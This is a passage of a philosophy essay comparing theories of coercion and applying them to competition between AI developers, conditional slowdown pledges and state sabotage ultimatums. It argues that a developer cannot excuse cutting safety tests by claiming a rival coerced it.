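David Zimmerman stays closest to the usual distinction between threats and offers. As Kiener explains, Zimmerman thinks a threat coerces when it would leave someone worse off than the predictive baseline, and an offer can coerce if the person making it actively prevents the recipient from being better off. An employer who offers a worker a badly paid job while stopping them from looking for work elsewhere is coercing them, but an employer who only makes the offer is not.

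On Zimmerman's theory, the ultimatum is coercive because the target expected to keep using its data centers, whether or not the sabotage would be justified. If the threatening state had already decided on sabotage and then proposed to hold off, the predictive baseline would make its proposal an offer instead of a threat, as it did for Nozick's slave owner. But the offer would still be coercive, because that state would itself be preventing the target from running its program in peace.

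The pledge is usually a harmless offer, since A would have kept scaling without it. B could object that A prevents it from being better off, because B would gain most if A stopped scaling. But a travel agent prevents customers from having free holidays in the same sense, and selling holidays isn't coercive. Zimmerman's condition, that the proposer prevents the recipient from being better off, is plausible only if "prevents" means blocking something the recipient could have had from someone else. Suppose A bought most of the available AI chips and then offered to rent some to B if B dropped a product. That offer could be coercive even if A had breached no duty by buying the chips.

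Feinberg counts more offers as coercive. On his account, the lecherous millionaire coerces the mother, although he did nothing to make her child ill, because he arranges her options so that she must comply or suffer something unacceptable. Company A's pledge could work similarly if B's managers believe that continuing the race would probably kill everyone. A then offers them a way out on one condition, and they may feel they can't refuse. Unlike the mother, who didn't cause her child's illness, B is helping to cause the danger it fears. B therefore has less to complain about, but it is under no less pressure, and pressure is what Feinberg measures.

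Lamond thinks people making threats propose a consequence because it is unwelcome, so whether the pledge is coercive depends on A's motives. A company that sees no point in pausing alone would keep scaling even if B didn't mind, so it isn't using its scaling as pressure. But if A would rather slow down in any case, and vows to scale only to frighten B, the pledge is coercive. The ultimatum is normally coercive too, because the threatening state announces the sabotage in advance, hoping the target will dread it. Lamond also thinks coercion need not succeed. A government that defied the ultimatum would still have faced coercion, though the ultimatum would not have coerced it into rushing.

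Serena Olsaretti argues that a threat coerces if it would leave someone "unacceptably" worse off, judged by an objective list of needs. This standard makes it harder for companies to claim that a rival coerces them, because a company has no bodily needs and its engineers can find other work if it falls from first place to third. Governments threatened with sabotage have a better case, because disabling a data center could shut down hospitals that depend on it. But if the sabotage would only stop a training run, it might not deprive anyone of something they need, and the threat might not coerce even if carrying it out would be illegal.

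Olsaretti also distinguishes between choosing whether to play a game and choosing which moves to make. Workers who can pick between a dozen employers may still have no choice about working for one of them. Developers often describe the AI race this way, as if they could decide how to compete but not whether to. But a company that stops building frontier AI doesn't face starvation, as workers without a job might. A country's citizens are closer to the workers' position, since they can't leave a world in which another state is far ahead. Even then, having no acceptable alternative may make a choice involuntary without showing that anyone coerced it.

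### Power to enforce a decision

Anderson thinks these theories start from the wrong place. Since Nozick, most philosophers have treated coercion as a way of putting pressure on someone's will. Anderson returns to an older view, on which coercion is the use of superior power to enforce a decision. On this view, locking someone in a cell is as good an example of coercion as threatening them. He quotes J. R. Lucas, who in 1966 defined force by what happens to a man "irrespective of how recalcitrant" he is.

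Lucas's idea suggests a simple test of coercion, which is what happens to a party that refuses to give in. A developer that ignores its rival can go on testing its models for as long as its money lasts, whereas a government that ignores the ultimatum has its data centers shut down. The pledge isn't coercive by this test either, because company B can refuse to give in and keep scaling as before. A's power over B would be different if A controlled something B couldn't do without. Anderson's example is banks and payment companies, which can severely limit what a person can do by shutting them out, especially if there are only a few such companies and they act together. The few suppliers of advanced chips and cloud computing could have similar power over a developer.

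Anderson would not call every ultimatum coercive. He imagines that Smith demands $50 from Jones and threatens to smash Jones's car with a sledgehammer. Whether this is coercion depends on whether Jones could lock the car in a garage or do equal damage to Smith, whether the police would help, and what Smith would gain by carrying out the threat. A government threatened with sabotage might likewise spread its computers over many sites, or threaten the other side's data centers in return. Anderson holds that a target who neutralizes the coercer's power this way escapes coercion. So the same ultimatum might coerce a small country but not China or the United States.

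Anderson's account also bears on a rival that threatens the public, for instance by saying it will release a model without safety tests unless a developer drops a partnership. In 2005 the owners of a rabbit called Toby announced online that they would kill and cook him unless people who objected paid them $50,000. Anderson denies that anyone who paid was coerced, because they acted out of affection and had no obligation to save Toby. Parents whose child has been kidnapped are different, because they have a duty to protect the child. A developer that gives in to prevent a dangerous release falls between these two cases. It has some duty to help prevent a disaster, but not a parent's duty, and it may also have given in for the sake of its own business.

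Having strength is different from using it, as in Anderson's example of the large man and the small woman. Lovett (2024) helps explain why in *The Egalitarian Objection to Coercion*, which argues that coercion is objectionable because it puts the victim under the coercer's power. A mugger whose gun is still hidden could threaten anyone who walks past, but threatening violence usually has drawbacks for him. Once he has drawn the gun, controlling the victim has fewer drawbacks, so he has more power over them. A state that builds up its AI program without demanding anything is like the mugger whose gun is still hidden.

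### Coercion as a wrong and coercion as a bad

Part of the disagreement may come from using "coercion" for two complaints. Garnett (2018), in *Coercion: The Wrong and the Bad*, argues that people sometimes mean that the coercer wronged the victim, and sometimes that being under another person's control made the victim's life worse.

He thinks moralized theories are broadly right about coercion as a wrong, and supports this with two cases much like the two nightclub threats. You can ask for your money back if you paid a $50 bribe demanded by a public pharmacist who should have dispensed the medicine free, but not if you paid a private pharmacist $50 as a fair price.

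Other cases seem coercive although nobody has violated a right. In one of Garnett's examples, a woman is desperately in love with a man who dislikes her religion. He says he will leave her unless she cuts ties with her religious community, and she does. He has a right to leave, so on a moralized theory he doesn't coerce her. Yet she has given up something important because he had power over her and used it. Garnett thinks this is coercion as a bad. His three conditions for it together mean that one person has subjected another to a "foreign will".

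1. The victim acts because they believe it is the only way to avoid something intolerable.
2. The other person has acted in order to get them to do it, either by making that belief true or, if it is false, by making them hold it.
3. The other person's reasons for wanting this are not just the reasons that move the victim.

A rival that simply scales up its AI development doesn't meet the second condition, however desperate the developer under pressure is. Garnett points out that you are subject to someone's will if they sabotage a bridge to make you change your route, but not if you change it because they warn you the bridge is unsafe. The rival is more like a haulage company whose trucks have worn the bridge out, because it caused the problem without trying to redirect anyone.

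Garnett also describes a looser kind of subjection. A violent husband lashes out whenever he doesn't get his way, so his wife caters to his wishes. He may be too self-absorbed to notice, and so not intend to control her, but she is still subject to his will. A developer might be subject to its rival's will in this way if it were trying to satisfy the rival, but a developer that speeds up is doing what its rival least wants.

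The third condition helps judge the pledge. Garnett imagines giving someone in terrible pain a painkiller so that they will take it and feel better. Both want the same thing for the same reason, so the patient isn't under a foreign will. If the giver also wants to test a new drug and the patient doesn't care about the test, the patient is under a foreign will in that respect. Similarly, if A and B both want a slowdown because they fear a catastrophe, A doesn't coerce B. If A also wants to protect its lead, B may be serving a purpose it doesn't share. Even then, the first condition fails unless B believes that continuing the race would be intolerable.

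A company faces a further difficulty in claiming to be the victim of coercion as a bad. The loss Garnett describes is that people miss out on running their own lives, and it is hard to see how a corporation could suffer that loss. Its managers could say that they spend their days serving someone else's purposes, but those purposes are usually their investors'. Garnett grants that competition tends to reduce this kind of coercion, since a worker with two acceptable job offers isn't subject to either employer's will. By the same reasoning, a developer that can choose between investors is freer than one that depends on a single backer.

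### Hale and the power to exclude

None of these theories makes plain scaling coercive. A developer pressed by a rival's scaling can find a wider definition of coercion in *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State* (Hale, 1923). Robert Hale, an American law professor, was answering economists who thought that a market left alone by the government was free of coercion. He pointed out that the law forbids you to eat a particular bag of peanuts unless you pay the owner five cents. It also forbids workers without property to eat anyone else's food or farm anyone else's land, so they must take a job on some owner's terms or starve. Workers push back by withholding their labor, and customers by withholding their money. Hale called all of this coercion, but added that "to call an act coercive is not by any means to condemn it".

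Hale would have counted the pledge as coercion. In one of his examples, a man pays another to stay out of a particular business. Most people would deny that this is coercion unless the second man planned to enter the business only to extract the payment. Hale thought they relied on a moral judgment about who deserves to be paid, and he wanted to keep such judgments out of the definition. Company A likewise offers to give up something it is free to do if B slows down. Michael Gorr held a similar view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, he accepted that if Jones hates Smith's habit of watching television, Smith coerces Jones by offering to change it for a fee.

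Plain scaling fits Hale's account less easily than it seems to. The rival owns its model, and the law stops others from using it without permission, but the pressed developer is hurrying because its customers can spend their money elsewhere, not because it can't use that model. On his view, the customers and investors are coercing the developer, while the rival only gives customers another option. Hale also thought that coercion involves another person's will. An owner who feeds his slaves so that they can work is responding to facts of nature, but an employer who raises wages to keep his workers is yielding to their will. Likewise, a developer that speeds up is yielding to customers who want better models, not to its rival.

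Suppose the rival publishes its model for anyone to download and use free of charge. The law then does nothing to keep the developer under pressure from using the model, and that developer may lose its customers even faster. So the pressure can't come from the rival's power to exclude.

A rival excludes others when it buys up scarce chips or signs an exclusive contract for data. Hale would call that coercive even if the rival demanded nothing. But a chip shortage makes it harder for a developer to speed up, so it could explain hurried safety tests only if the developer chose to cut the computing power it used for testing.

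### Zwolinski's middle course

The philosopher Matt Zwolinski defends a compromise in *Are Markets Coercive?* (2026), rejecting both the libertarian view that voluntary exchange can't be coercive and Hale's view that coercion is everywhere.

Libertarians define coercion as a violation of rights, so they can call a market free of coercion only by assuming that its property rights are just. They then can't use the absence of coercion as evidence that those rights are just. Hale's definition, by contrast, is too broad. If a factory owner coerces people by keeping them out of his factory, then a woman who refuses to give a kidney to a dying patient coerces the patient, since the law protects her body as it protects the factory. Hale also thought that transferring property from one group to another only transfers the power to coerce and leaves the total unchanged. Zwolinski points out that this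 would mean there is as much coercion in Sweden as in North Korea. The concept would then be useless for criticizing either country.

Zwolinski therefore separates two questions. Whether coercion exists is a factual matter. It exists if someone's options are restricted by another person's power, with an institution such as the legal system behind it. A zoning law that blocks a road is coercion, but a landslide that blocks it isn't. How much the coercion matters is a moral question, and he proposes three things to consider:

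1. how important the lost options are;
2. what alternatives remain;
3. how direct the compulsion is, from control of someone's body at one end to the remote effects of property law at the other.

In a company town with one employer, starvation wages and dangerous work, the coercion is serious on all three counts. If workers can choose among many decent employers and fall back on unemployment insurance, property law still restricts them, but the restriction matters much less. Clauses that make employees waive their right to sue are harder to judge. Their importance depends partly on whether most employers insist on them, since workers can avoid them if only a few do.

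The same questions can rank complaints about AI development. A small developer that can get computing power only from one competitor is in a position similar to that of a worker in a company town. If a dozen companies would rent it computing power, losing one supplier is an inconvenience. The ultimatum ranks high if the target would lose systems its people depend on, and lower if it would lose only one experimental model.

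Plain scaling doesn't reach the ranking stage, at least if the rival excludes no one. Customers who leave for a better product reduce the options of the developer under pressure, but the rival hasn't used the law or any other institution to restrict those options. In Lovett's example, a new coffee shop may put others out of business without wronging them. On Zwolinski's definition, it usually doesn't coerce them either, because nobody has enforced anything against them.

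A reader of Zwolinski's blog pointed out that the definition leaves out a bandit who says "your money or your life", who has no institution behind him but obviously coerces his victim. Zwolinski treats a mugger as a clear case of serious coercion, so the definition should also cover people who use force on their own. This matters for private hackers, who might threaten to sabotage a developer without any government's support. The broader definition still wouldn't cover ordinary competition, since a competitor that sells a better model uses neither force nor legal power against the developer.

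### Comparing the verdicts

In each case in the table, the party under pressure does what the list above describes. The last row gives Garnett's account of coercion as a bad, because he accepts a moralized theory of coercion as a wrong.

| Theory | Plain scaling | Conditional pledge | State program without demands | Ultimatum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wertheimer | No | Only if A's scaling would wrong B and B can't reasonably refuse | No | Yes, if the sabotage would wrong the target and it has no reasonable alternative |
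| Zimmerman | No | Only if A would otherwise have slowed, or is blocking B's other options | No | Yes |
| Feinberg | No | Yes, if B finds continued racing intolerable | No | Yes, if the target finds the sabotage intolerable |
| Lamond | No | Only if A would scale just to put pressure on B | No | Yes |
| Anderson | No | No | No | Yes, unless the target can block it or hit back |
| Olsaretti | No | No, if refusing leaves B where it was | No | Yes, if people would lose something they need |
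| Hale | Not by the rival | Yes | Not by the rival state | Yes |
| Zwolinski | Not by a rival that excludes no one | No, because it closes off nothing by force or law | Not if the state excludes no one | Yes, more or less seriously |
| Garnett | No | Only if B finds racing intolerable and doesn't share A's aim | No | Yes, if the target sees no bearable alternative and doesn't share the aim |

None of the writers listed in the table says that a rival coerces others just by scaling. So a developer under pressure from a rival gains little by arguing that Wertheimer was wrong to require wrongdoing, because its claim to have been coerced also fails for other reasons.

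Dropping the requirement of wrongdoing makes the most difference to the ultimatum. Suppose a government is about to seize unchecked power over every other country, and sabotage would be a justified way to stop it. On Wertheimer's theory, the threat of sabotage wrongs nobody and so doesn't coerce. On Zimmerman's and Lamond's theories, it still coerces the government, as the police officer coerces the gunman. Dropping the requirement also explains the disagreements about the pledge, since Feinberg and Hale accept that a company can coerce by offering to give up something it has a right to do.

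Suppose a government bans the sale of advanced chips to another country and attaches no condition. Wertheimer would find no coercion because the government has made no proposal. Hale and Zwolinski would find coercion because the law keeps foreign companies from buying chips they want. Zwolinski would then consider how much the companies needed the chips and whether they could get them elsewhere. Such a ban gives a country a more specific complaint than a rival's rapid progress does.

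### The case against building in wrongdoing

Critics call moralized theories of coercion circular. As Hale put it, someone may have a vague feeling against a kind of economic pressure, discover that it is "coercive", and condemn it for that reason. If "coercive" already means "morally unjustified", they have only said that the pressure is unjustified because it is unjustified. A developer would reason this way if it said that a rival's scaling is wrong because it coerces, and that it coerces because it is wrong.

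Wertheimer's theory doesn't require that circular reasoning. A threat to break a contract is wrong because people should keep their agreements, and we can know that without deciding whether the threat is coercive. The objection applies only to people who have no separate argument that the threatened act is wrong.

A related charge is that moralized theories make the concept of coercion redundant, because if you must show that the rival acted wrongly before you can call its conduct coercive, you could just accuse it of acting wrongly. Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Academic Philosophy* quotes a writer who sees a problem with both kinds of theory. On a moralized theory, you have to settle an act's moral status before you can call it coercive, and on a non-moralized theory, calling it coercive tells you nothing about its moral status.

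The charge of redundancy is partly right. When a developer accuses a rival of breaking an agreement, adding "coercion" contributes little. But the claim of coercion matters more when the developer is defending its own conduct, because Wertheimer's choice prong also requires that the victim was entitled to give in. In one of Garnett's cases, a customs officer threatens to seize a rich traveler's $110 necktie unless he pays a $100 bribe. The officer wrongs the traveler and should return the money, but the same threat wouldn't excuse the traveler for smuggling a weapon.

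Kiener also reports the complaint that moralized theories reverse the order of explanation. Many people would say that a mugging is wrong partly because it is coercive, whereas these theories say it is coercive because it is wrong. Anderson points out that a threat turns a theft into a robbery, which is a more serious crime, so the threat must add something to the loss of the wallet. A defender of Wertheimer can reply that it adds a proposal to injure or kill, and that people have rights against injury as well as against theft. This explains the robbery well enough, but not why a lawful threat of prison also seems to many people to need special justification.

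The police officer's order is the hardest case for moralized theories. Wertheimer's category of justified coercion might cover it, since shooting someone is a pro tanto wrong, but Garnett shows that this reasoning would count too much as coercion. Suppose I won't let you climb into my walled garden unless you sign a contract. Restricting your movement is also a pro tanto wrong, but it would be absurd to say that I coerced you into signing and that the contract is therefore void. Requiring more than a minor, justified wrong would exclude the garden case, but it might also exclude the officer's order.

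Garnett's own solution is more convincing. Coercion is bad for the gunman, since the officer makes him act against his will, but nobody wrongs him. We can say the same of a driver who stays sober only because the law threatens a fair penalty, or of a dangerous government that stops its program under a justified ultimatum. We can then use a non-moralized account to judge how much freedom people have lost and a moralized one to assign blame.

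This also answers the pressed developer's best argument from Zwolinski's critique of libertarianism. The developer could say that people who call competition harmless because each company acts within its rights are assuming that the rules of competition are fair. The rules may be unfair if they reward companies for risking other people's lives. But that is a complaint about the rules, and the remedy is to change them. It gives the developer no more claim against its rival than its rival has against it.

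### What the label buys

Even if everyone accepted a broad definition and agreed that a rival had coerced a developer, perhaps by excluding it from the chips it needed, the developer would still have to explain why this should reduce its blame for endangering the public. According to Kiener, defenders of non-moralized theories often admit that they can't directly say when coercion excuses wrongdoing. To do that, they need either a claim about wrongful pressure or a judgment that the victim's alternatives were harmful enough. A developer that changed the definition to avoid Wertheimer's test would then still face the test's choice prong.

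If owning and selling things is enough for coercion, as it is under Hale's definition, the developer coerces its own customers and workers every day. Its rivals are in the same position, so all of them, including the most reckless, could plead coercion. Because every company in the industry has this excuse, it can't be used to distinguish a company that was trapped from one that wanted to win.

Anderson gives one reason coercion might reduce blame even without a moralized definition. States claim the sole right to use and regulate force, and in return they are supposed to protect people from private coercion. If a state fails to protect someone, it would be unfair for it to punish them for giving in. This could help a shopkeeper who breaks the law because a gang threatens to burn down his shop and the police won't come. It helps a developer much less when a supplier threatens to break a contract,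 because the developer can go to court. Governments have a better claim, since no higher authority will protect them from an ultimatum. But Anderson's reason is about punishment by the state that failed to protect the victim, and it is little help in deciding what the victim owes to strangers it has endangered.

Wright (2022), in *How to Do Away with Coercion in the Law*, argues that the law would do better without the concept of coercion. Nevada's highest court has accepted that threatening force against an object such as a telephone can be criminal coercion. But that label would hardly excuse someone who killed because of such a threat, or because of a threat to break a window. Wright recommends focusing on what matters in each case instead of looking for the right definition.

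US courts set a much higher bar for coercion as a full defense to a crime than Nevada did for the phone. Under the rule Wright describes in one group of federal cases, the defendant must have faced an immediate threat that gave them good reason to fear death or serious injury, and must have had no reasonable chance to avoid it. In one case, a man said a gang leader had threatened to have several of his close relatives killed unless he robbed banks to pay a drug debt. The court indicated that even a threat like that is no defense if he had an alternative to committing the crimes.

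A lesser threat could sometimes reduce the sentence instead. When sentencing, courts could consider threatened damage to property, but not financial hardship, however severe. Wright finds no obvious reason for the difference, and it may be arbitrary. But a developer that says it cut its safety tests to avoid losing customers is pleading financial hardship.
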